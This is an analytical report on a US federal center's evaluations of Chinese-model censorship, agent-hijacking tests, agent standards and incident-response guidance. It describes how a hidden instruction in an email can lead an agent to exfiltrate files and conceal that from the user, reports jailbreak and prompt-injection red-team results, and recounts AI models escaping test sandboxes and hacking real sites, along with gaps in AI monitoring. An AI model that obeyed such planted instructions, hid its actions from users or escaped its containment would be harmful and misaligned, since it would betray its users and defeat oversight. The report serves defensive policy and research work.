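The assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 have no censorship section, and the September 2026 assessment of GLM-5.3 appears to cover only cyberattacks. NIST seems to have given no reason for this. The plan leaves publication to the center's discretion, but measuring censorship is one of the few tasks the center leads alone, and the last published result is a year old.

### What "four times as many" means

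NIST summarized the DeepSeek result by saying that the company's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. This ratio doesn't show how common the behavior is. If a Chinese model endorsed the party line in 10 of 200 answers and an American model did so in 2 of 200, the ratio would be five to one, but the rates would be 5% and 1%. Counts of 100 and 20 would give the same ratio, with rates of 50% and 10%.

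Ratios of small counts are also unstable. In the 10-against-2 example, the ratio would fall from 5 to 3.3 if the American model's count rose from 2 to 3. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points for the difference and from about 1.1 to 22 for the ratio.

The same arithmetic applied to V3.1 gives a mixed result. If the scores were simple shares of 190 answers, 5% would be nine or ten answers and the American models' 2–3% would be four to six, a gap that chance could easily produce. In Chinese, 12% would be about 23 answers, and chance is a poor explanation for that. So the evidence against V3.1 is solid in Chinese and thin in English, which the single figure of "four times" hides. (It also pools several DeepSeek models, including the more heavily censored R1-0528.)

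The score is the average percentage of talking points a model repeats, not the percentage of answers that contain them. Suppose the center lists four talking points for each question. A model could score 5% by repeating all four in one answer out of 20, or by including just one in one answer out of five. A user would probably notice the first model sooner, and the second might be more persuasive.

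Ratios are useful. If people asked each model a million such questions, the rates of 5% and 1% would mean 50,000 party-line answers from one and 10,000 from the other. NIST could have included the rates and counts beside the ratio in its summary.

### Telling refusal, evasion and falsehood apart

A model can avoid telling the truth about 1989 in several ways, and each takes a different method to catch. The examples here are invented:

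| Kind of answer | Example | How a grader can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to discuss the topic | Search for stock phrases |
| Evasion | It describes the square's architecture | Check whether the answer addresses the question |
| Omission | It describes the protests but stops before the army arrives | Compare with a list of facts |
| False statement | It claims that nobody died | Compare with the historical record |
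| Endorsement | It claims that the crackdown kept China stable | Compare with a list of official positions |

Refusals are the easiest form of censorship to count, since a short program can search for phrases such as "I can't discuss". *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that such searches miss a lot of censorship, because leading Chinese models also change the subject, leave information out or substitute state narratives, so it used a language model as the judge instead. The judge in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, labels each flawed answer as a refusal, as reframing or bending key facts, or as lying.

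It isn't always clear whether an answer is a false statement or an endorsement. In July 2025 the company NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested five Chinese chatbots on false claims that Beijing promotes. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, counted among the failures both "Taiwan is a part of China" and the claim that there is no such thing as a Taiwanese president. Taiwan elects a president, so the second is false. The first is a claim about sovereignty, on which the United States has long avoided taking a position. A chatbot that states it as settled fact is taking Beijing's side, but a fact-checker and a political scientist might classify that answer differently.

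What to do with refusals matters even more. The AI testing company Vals AI scored 25 models from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most), and Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, lets readers count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out. Take a hypothetical model that gets 100 questions, refuses 40, criticizes the government in 30 answers, gives 20 mixed answers and sides with Beijing in 10:

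- With refusals as 0, the score is (10 − 30) / 100 = −0.20.
- With refusals as +1, it is (10 + 40 − 30) / 100 = +0.20.
- Without refusals, it is (10 − 30) / 60 ≈ −0.33.

The same 100 answers can make the model look critical of Beijing or friendly to it, depending on how they are scored. CAISI's definition doesn't count a flat refusal as agreement with a talking point, so a model that refused every question might well score 0% on a chart that CAISI labels "higher is more censored". The center would do better to publish a refusal rate next to the alignment score.

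It would also need to publish that rate for American models. *Model Audit*, which tested newer models on questions about various countries' leaders, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The refusals often cited a policy of not interfering in politics and concerned leaders outside China. The audit excluded any prompt that a model refused in either English or Chinese, which is reasonable for measuring slant but discards most of the evidence of models withholding answers.

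Model graders' mistakes matter most when the true rates are low. If a grader wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers, the 10 and 2 endorsements in the earlier example become about 16 and 8, and the ratio between them falls from five to two. Graders can also share the slant of the models they grade. *Model Audit* reports that the study whose method it follows used GPT-4o to judge the GPT models and Claude Opus to judge the Claude models. The usual remedy is for people to grade a sample by hand and report how often they disagree with the model.

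### How the questions decide the result

Published rates of censored or party-line answers from Chinese models range from about 5% to 85%, largely because testers ask different questions. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek, which refused to answer 85% of them, The Washington Times reported. One question, which many people would call loaded, was how to get around media controls to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei.

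*R1dacted* (2025) presents 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in DeepSeek's R1. V3, the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek developed R1, censored its answers to 1,344 of them, or 13.4%. V3 may be less censored than R1, but the researchers chose the prompts because they triggered censorship in R1, so R1 was bound to look more censored.

The German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech article about the results. These figures aren't directly comparable with the center's 7% and 26%, which count only agreement with particular talking points. Aleph Alpha measured the share of balanced answers and counted every refusal, dodge and piece of doctrine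 as a failure.

| Tester | Model | What the tester counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center, 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1, in English | Agreement with party talking points | 5% |
| *R1dacted* | DeepSeek V3 | Censored responses to prompts that trip R1 | 13.4% |
| The center, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, in Chinese | Agreement with party talking points | About 26% |
| NewsGuard | Five Chinese chatbots | Failure to give accurate information about a false claim | 60% |
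| Aleph Alpha | Three Chinese developers' models | Answers that were not balanced | 59–83% |
| Promptfoo | DeepSeek | Rejected questions | 85% |

Control questions make censorship rates much easier to interpret. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired each of 32 sensitive questions about China with a similar question about another place. It matched Tiananmen Square with the 1970 Kent State shootings, Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans, and Tibet with Western Sahara. Each topic came in four tones, from neutral to provocative. In 29 of the 32 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored the question about China and answered the other. This is a weak criterion when many models are tested, but the design rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model avoids all grim history. An American model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, answered all 64 questions.

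To separate censorship from ordinary caution, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) removes the political content from a prompt and checks whether the model still refuses. If it no longer refuses, the political content caused the refusal. The paper also reports that Qwen 2.5 refused questions sensitive in China but answered ones sensitive in France.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how four Chinese and four American models respond to 58 pairs of harmful requests. Each pair has one political and one non-political request of similar severity. Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese models refuse 30% of the political requests and 10% of the others, while the American models refuse 12% and 8%. The Chinese models are stricter in general, but the part specific to politics is (30 − 10) − (12 − 8) = 16 percentage points. With only eight models, chance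 could plausibly explain such a gap, so the researchers check how many of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. The result passes the usual 5% test only if the real gap is among the three largest.

Ozerov found that most of the models, including American ones, were more favorable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, though the differences were much larger for Chinese models. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that earlier research had found the same of GPT-4o and Claude Opus. This is probably because state-controlled media produce much of the Chinese text that every developer trains on.

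Ozerov's other results make it hard to give each model a single censorship score. Models generally leaned less pro-China when told that a US company had deployed them or when run as coding agents. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially and prompted models to reason about which answer the tester expected. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed official positions instead, so tracking refusals alone would make Chinese models appear to be opening up.

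### Why the weights and the app can differ

The responses users see in DeepSeek's own app depend on the model's weights, on instructions DeepSeek adds before the user's message, and on filters that check the question or the answer. A company that downloads the weights doesn't get those instructions or filters.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test from February and March 2025 in which researchers asked R1, through DeepSeek's paid service, to comment in Chinese on 646 politically sensitive topics and, for comparison, 20 harmless ones. For some topics, the service returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. This error almost certainly comes from a filter outside the model.

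The weights also carry censorship of their own, according to *R1dacted*. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison that suggests otherwise. On 100 China-sensitive questions, R1's answers differed consistently from those of mostly Western models, but the answers from the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not stand out. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Amazon may use different settings or add instructions, and a model can censor some answers without standing out on average. But a claim that R1 is censored is incomplete unless it specifies whose copy was tested.

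Some developers have long kept separate versions of their models. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* (2024) found that Alibaba's and Baichuan's models answered differently on Hugging Face than on platforms aimed at China, while DeepSeek's followed the party line on both.

Because CAISI tested the downloaded weights, its scores don't describe what users of DeepSeek's app see. The app could have a lower alignment score, because a filter that blocks an answer also blocks any propaganda in it. CAISI noted in its GLM-5.2 report that tests of developers' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

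### What further training changes

Because R1's weights are public, other people can modify the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how groups have done this, either by training it further on factual answers to questions it used to avoid or by finding and removing the parameters most closely tied to censorship. Both methods reportedly reduced refusals while leaving the model's other abilities largely intact.

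It's also possible to adjust a model while it runs. *Refusal Steering* did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which had refused to say what young Chinese people think of their political system. The adjusted model gave a balanced answer and didn't swing to anti-Chinese propaganda. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3. The researchers then turned the feature up and down through 17 settings on 30 neutral questions and had a Claude model grade the answers. If this works reliably, the center could look for political training inside a model without having to think of a question that reveals it.

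Retraining doesn't remove all of a Chinese model's political lean. Ozerov found that some retrained Qwen models had a lower pro-China lean but that the original's lean could still appear. MPF's *Guided Intelligence*, published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove what Beijing calls the guidance of public opinion. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, quotes a finding, evidently from the same study, that of ten companies' models, "none were completely free of Chinese information guidance". That is a demanding standard, and American models might fail it too, since they also repeat some party lines. Still, a developer who retrains a model on a thousand questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang can't be sure how it will label Taiwan in a sales report.

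Censorship in Chinese models is becoming a practical matter for American companies. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Qwen has more than 3 billion downloads and that Airbnb and Uber use it. The center has published no tests of retrained versions, though they may be what most American customers encounter.

### The rule for American models

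American models also face a political standard when the government buys them. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", one of three orders Trump signed the day the Action Plan came out, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. It must also be ideologically neutral, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideological dogma.

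The White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The agency buying a model does the checking, mostly by reviewing the vendor's acceptable-use policy, documents describing the model, and instructions for users. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more detail can ask how the developer trained the model and what bias tests it ran. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

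No government laboratory runs a common test, and the two regimes also cover different things. The order addresses what a developer did on purpose, and a vendor can meet much of the requirement by disclosing its instructions to the model. The center's test counts party-line answers whatever their cause. If an American model picked up a slant from Chinese newspapers, the slant would count against it in the center's test but probably wouldn't break the order's neutrality principle.

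### Should the center test only foreign models for bias?

The best argument for the present arrangement is that China has an official line and its government requires developers to follow it. The center can list the talking points and check whether models repeat them. The United States has no comparable list, and a federal office that decided which answers about abortion or immigration were neutral would be grading speech for whichever party held the White House. That ought to worry people on both sides, including those who want American chatbots audited. Foreign influence is also a national-security question, which puts it within the center's remit.

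Some evidence suggests that the difference between the models is specific to China. The audit that compared R1 with Amazon's copy also included 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States, and found no significant divergence between any of the models. But it measured each model against the others, so it would miss a slant on American politics that they all shared. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shared slant on surveys of values, where both Chinese and American models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

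One objection is to the method. The center asked American models the same questions about China that it asked Chinese models, but none about topics embarrassing to the United States, so foreign readers can easily dismiss the results. Asking about both countries isn't difficult. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) measured models' bias on American and Chinese issues in both languages.

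A policy that covers only Chinese products also misses some of the influence it is meant to find. Ozerov found that models including OpenAI's newest image model used official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. His ranking puts MiMo V2.6 Pro, made by the Chinese company Xiaomi, between Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the French Mistral Large 4. A model's nationality is a reasonable first guess at its politics, but a buyer who wants to avoid Beijing's line would learn more from the model's answers in the language the buyer's customers use.

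The center could partly answer both arguments by adding matched factual questions, such as pairing Tiananmen Square with Kent State, and publishing every model's answers. Whether soldiers shot students at Kent State in 1970 isn't a partisan matter, so the center would not have to define neutrality. But the list might not stay uncontroversial for long. The same Action Plan has NIST remove misinformation and diversity from its risk framework, and a question on slavery or the 2020 election would put the center's staff in an uncomfortable position. They could settle the list of pairs before testing any model, as the center says it did with its capability benchmarks.

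## Standards and security for AI agents

The Action Plan has no action on standards for AI agents, so the center's work on them rests on older and broader authority. On 8 January 2026 the center published a request for information on agent security in the Federal Register. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites two passages of the agency's statute. One covers research on measuring AI systems and best practices for them, including their robustness to attack, and the other covers collecting data and helping industry improve its products.

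The center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. NIST announced it without citing a statute, an executive order or the Action Plan. The initiative fits the first of the six functions Lutnick set for the center, on security guidelines and voluntary standards, but none of the six mentions agents. In effect, the center chose this task itself within a general remit. Nobody set a deadline for it, and a new director could drop it without disobeying an instruction.

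### How an email can hijack an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email. One message looks like an invoice but contains instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions are to send the five largest files in the user's cloud drive to an outside address and to leave this out of the summary. If the agent complies, the user gets a good summary and doesn't know the files were sent.

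This can happen because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one continuous text. Older software had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed in databases by sending commands and data separately. Current language models generally lack this separation, as NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains.

Developers train models to distrust instructions that arrive in emails or web pages, and they add filters that look for suspicious text. Both reduce attacks, but they work by recognizing patterns, so an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction until one version gets through. The defenses also can't reject everything that reads like an instruction, because ordinary email is full of legitimate requests, such as "please send Dana the signed form by noon", and an assistant that ignored them would be of little use.

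Limits outside the model are more dependable. An ordinary program could block the agent from sending files to any address the user has never written to, whatever the model outputs. The hidden line might still mislead the model, but the program would block the transfer. The drawback is that the agent would need the user's approval whenever the user had a new client.

### The center's hijacking tests

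The center published its first tests in January 2025, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each scenario, an agent gets a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

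The agent ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models of the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the system in advance.

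The staff added their own malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted website and sending a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day. Across one set of five tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single attempt and 80% of the time when the testers allowed 25 attempts. If every attempt had been an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have worked, so the average includes some attacks that consistently failed. Attacks usually got the agent to run a malicious script. They rarely got it to complete an elaborate task that involved emailing out the user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom, which would have done far more damage.

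The center's newer evidence on American models comes from a public competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. According to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the center contributed to the method of analysis and receives data from the contest. Three of its staff co-wrote the resulting paper.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 participants against 13 frontier models. The 41 scenarios included agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded, including some against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's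 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% is less reassuring than it sounds. An attacker who sent 200 different messages, each with an independent 0.5% chance, would have a

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

chance of at least one success. The rate also counts every rough draft the participants tried. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked on the same model again, so an attacker can often reuse a good one.

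On the other hand, the contestants could see the whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers usually lack. The rates are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often hijackings happen in practice.

The comparisons suggest that more capable models will not solve the problem by themselves. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against models with higher scores on a hard science benchmark, but the correlation was only −0.31, which chance could easily produce with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than the model's general ability.

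Attacks also transfer from one model to another. Those that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the other models, but none of the attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical messages, which told the model it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that developers need defenses in the system around the model as well as better training.

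Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them more vulnerable to the attacks. In a follow-up test, 30% of the attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off. All 13 models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are out of date. Gray Swan has continued to run the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which lists the center among the partners, records rounds through August 2026.

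### What companies and researchers asked for

The January request for information covered agents that make lasting changes outside their own system, for example by sending a payment or deleting a file. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The center asked about attacks through the data an agent reads, backdoors planted in a model, and models that cause harm without having been tampered with, including those that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". Lutnick had dropped system autonomy from the list of risks, and this last topic partly restored it, for American agents as much as for Chinese ones.

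The center said in NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* that it would use the responses in voluntary guidelines and in its own evaluations. Comments closed on 9 March, and two months later the center published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organizations share information, and promote standards.

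*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest from the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, found more than 80 substantive filings. The most common request was for NIST to add material on agents to its existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and CSET made this request.

Perplexity, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum argued for at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model, like the program that blocks unknown addresses in the email example. Others wanted agents to run in isolated environments with access only to what they need. Several companies wanted the need for human approval to depend on the stakes of the action. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without anyone checking.

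Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an agent does harm using access it legitimately has. In the email example, nobody broke into anything, so a company following the usual definition might not know whether it had an incident to report.

Google also asked for shared benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin wanted a public catalog of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software. Trade associations mostly wanted whatever NIST produced to stay voluntary.

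### The initiative's three parts

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three "pillars":

| Part | What goes in | Who does the work | Public results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | Technical meetings, analyses of gaps in existing standards, listening sessions | NIST convenes and drafts guidelines; industry and standards bodies write the standards | The summary of responses; apparently no guidelines for agents |
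| Open protocols | Developers' accounts of what stops agents from working together; federal grants | The National Science Foundation funds open-source projects; NIST looks for barriers | Apparently nothing specific to the initiative |
| Research on security and identity | Hijacking tests, comments on a concept paper | The center and the Information Technology Laboratory | The competition paper; a blog post, a summary of comments and an online resource hub on identity |

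For the first part, the center relies heavily on meetings. It planned to hold listening sessions, starting in April 2026, on what was keeping particular sectors from adopting AI, especially agents. It does not appear to have published anything from them, so companies that didn't attend can't tell what the center learned or whether its plans changed as a result.

Shared protocols reduce the number of connections developers have to build between agents and other software. Connecting ten agents to 50 tools takes 500 custom connections, but only 60 with a shared protocol, because each agent and each tool needs just one. The best-known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which lets models find and use outside tools and data. In 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

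Both protocols existed before the initiative, and the government isn't writing a competing one. The National Science Foundation contributes money through an existing program for open-source software. This is probably the right division of labor, though it makes the initiative's effect hard to see. Easier connections also create security risks, because every new tool an agent can read from is another place for an attacker to leave instructions.

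### Giving agents an identity

The initiative's most developed work is on identity, and another part of NIST does it. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security systems from commercial products, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* on 5 February, before the center announced the initiative. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how a company should recognize an agent, verify its identity, and decide what it may do. They also want to link each agent to the person it acts for and log its actions.

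Much of the technology already exists. OAuth, a standard that MCP relies on, lets a user give an application a digital token with limited rights instead of a password. An agent might get a token that lets it read email for an hour. If a hidden instruction then told it to open the user's cloud drive, the token would not give it access. But an assistant that has to read files and send email needs permission for both, and after a hijacking it would still pass every identity check. Identifying the agent would then help mostly afterwards, because the log would show that the agent, not the user, had sent the files.

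Many deployments haven't got that far. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two NCCoE staff members, describes common shortcuts. People share their own passwords with agents, or give them permanent keys that sit unprotected in configuration files. Developers run agents under their own accounts, which gives the agents all of the developers' rights. The post also warns against relying too heavily on human approval, because people who get constant requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. This weakens the case for human approval, one of the most popular suggestions in the filings, unless agents ask only about the few actions that matter.

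The concept paper covers agents that a company runs for itself. It defers the harder case of outside agents, such as a customer's shopping assistant visiting a store's website, where the store may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November conference session, that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the standards NIST is considering, had told the center in its own filing that identity was a "critical and underexamined dimension of AI agent security". The foundation has an interest in this view, but the number of responses suggests that many others share it. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", and the planned practice guide has no public date.

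### Too late or too early?

Dziemian and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of organizations were already experimenting with AI agents. Nearly nine months after comments on agent security closed, the center seems to have published no guidelines based on them. The longer the guidelines take, the more companies will have built their systems around shared passwords and permanent keys, which are expensive to replace.

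The usual objection to early standards is that they would lock in the wrong designs. Wallsten and Oh Lam make a good case for this in agent identity, where several companies are promoting their own approaches. Whichever design NIST chose would become the default that everyone else had to build against. Even if the standard were voluntary, courts could treat it as the measure of reasonable care, agencies could write it into contracts, and insurers could require it. ACT, an association of app developers, was the only filer to warn that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't predict that standards will harm competition, and they think the market is too fragmented for one company to dictate the result.

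The center's own tests give another reason for caution. Known attacks hijacked an agent 11% of the time, but new attacks hijacked it 81% of the time. The agent would have passed a standard written in early 2025 around the known attacks, and any fixed list of attacks would have become just as outdated.

These are good reasons not to pick a protocol or settle on a fixed test, but much weaker reasons to publish nothing. The center could already recommend that agents that have read outside material should not be able to send a user's files to a new address unless something other than the model approves it. Companies could meet that requirement with almost any identity system, and it would stay useful as attacks change because it doesn't depend on recognizing them. Guidance on which identity system to use can reasonably wait until the NCCoE has built one and learned where it fails.

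## Security work with developers and other agencies

Under the Action Plan, the center also helps American AI developers protect their work from hackers, disloyal employees and other threats. It leads this work jointly with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

### Flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's products

Two months after the plan came out, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the center had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to find security problems in the two companies' advanced systems. Both companies published accounts of the improvements they made as a result.

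The center's staff found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. They were ordinary software weaknesses, but an attacker who also hijacked the agent could have used them to take over its computer session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The two institutes also found several ways past the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from giving dangerous answers, and Anthropic strengthened the filters.

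The OpenAI case shows what the center can add. A security engineer who saw only the software flaws might have judged them harmless, and an AI researcher testing for hijacking might never have looked for those flaws. NIST describes the center's team as scientists with expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity.

NIST attributes this work to the Action Plan, but also says the center had been helping developers with security "for the last year". That means the help began around September 2024, shortly after the first testing agreements and ten months before the plan.

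The announced work covers only part of the task. Fixing a flaw in ChatGPT mainly protects OpenAI's customers, but the plan also covers developers' trade secrets and staff. NIST's announcement doesn't mention insiders or theft, such as an employee copying a model's weights. It also doesn't name any of the federal agencies that share the lead. Those agencies may be advising companies privately, since no developer would want the government to publish the weak points in its security.

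### Incident response before and after July 2026

Incident-response teams investigate cyberattacks and restore the affected systems. The plan calls for NIST, including the center, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to prepare these teams for AI. The task covers standards, procedures and "fly-away kits", the portable equipment teams take to a victim's site.

NIST held its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. A scientist from the Information Technology Laboratory and one from the center presented the plan's task in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Another presentation, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), listed roles that AI can have in an incident. AI can be the target of an attack, help an attacker write more convincing phishing emails, or help a defender lure intruders into a decoy system. NIST and a playbook from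 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) used the same working definition, which covered AI as the target.

Developers test an AI agent's hacking skills by putting it in a sandbox with practice targets, often with its safeguards reduced. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from one of these sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's platform. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations and websites, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many researchers at the leading developers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer.

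Numbers like that are possible even if each test is fairly safe. If a company ran 100,000 tests, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape, it should expect ten escapes. But the vagueness of the estimate is worrying in itself, because a company with good monitoring would know how many of its agents had escaped.

Mario Vuksan, who runs a software-security company, argues in the op-ed *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the ready-made components that programmers download from public sites. His company sells protection against such problems, but the explanation is plausible because many tests require an agent to install software, so the sandbox needs some outside connection. The center's own tests had the same weakness when agents used their internet access to look up the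 answers.

### The ten practices

In October 2026, the center responded with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) by publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests. The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

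| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

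Suppose a developer wants to test overnight whether a new model can break into a practice network. Under the technical controls, its engineers would tell the agent exactly which machines it may attack and give it only the access it needs. They would block every network address outside a short approved list and send the remaining traffic through a monitored gateway. They would build the computers for this one test and discard them afterwards, so that the agent couldn't leave notes for another agent. They would also need a way to cut the agent off quickly.

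Most of this is standard security advice, but NIST, NSA and CISA also give an unusual warning that developers should expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Engineers therefore have to treat the model they are testing as a skilled intruder already inside their systems. They should also watch for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. This advice is closer than the 2025 work to the Action Plan's task of protecting developers from theft, though here the developer's own agent would commit the theft.

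The three agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. That has become normal at the leading companies, Chris Painter, the president of the AI testing nonprofit METR, told Congress in October. Companies use AI monitors because nobody can read the logs of 100,000 tests, but if a monitor flagged 0.5% of them, people could read those 500. If the monitor caught only eight of ten escapes, however, nobody would look at the other two. A simple program that raises an alarm whenever an agent contacts an unapproved address could catch some of the escapes the monitor misses.

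### What counts as losing control

The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. This definition is based on the source of the incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, such as a company's files. An agent could therefore cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorized payment or moving a piece of machinery. The agencies also want developers to track near-misses, which could reveal a weak control before an agent gets past it.

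This partly solves the problem Anthropic and Microsoft had raised about agents that do harm with access they legitimately have. Such harm can now count as a control incident if nobody told the agent to do it. If the agent followed instructions hidden in an email, the agencies treat the attacker as having instructed it. Hijacking therefore still falls under the older definition, which the companies thought fit agents poorly.

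The boundary will be hard to draw. An agent told to "get the hidden text by any means" that then breaks into a real website has arguably followed its instructions. The agencies' advice to state a task's limits clearly would help, since investigators could compare the agent's actions with a written scope. The NSA's press release (2026) makes the definition slightly less clear by describing control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under the guidance itself, an agent that escaped its sandbox but got no further than the developer's own network could still have caused an incident.

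The lack of a common severity score is a bigger gap. Some of the practices may apply only to serious incidents, but the agencies left the score for future work and told each organization to set its own criteria. Two companies could therefore rate the same escape differently, and a company that wanted to avoid attention would have a reason to rate it as minor.

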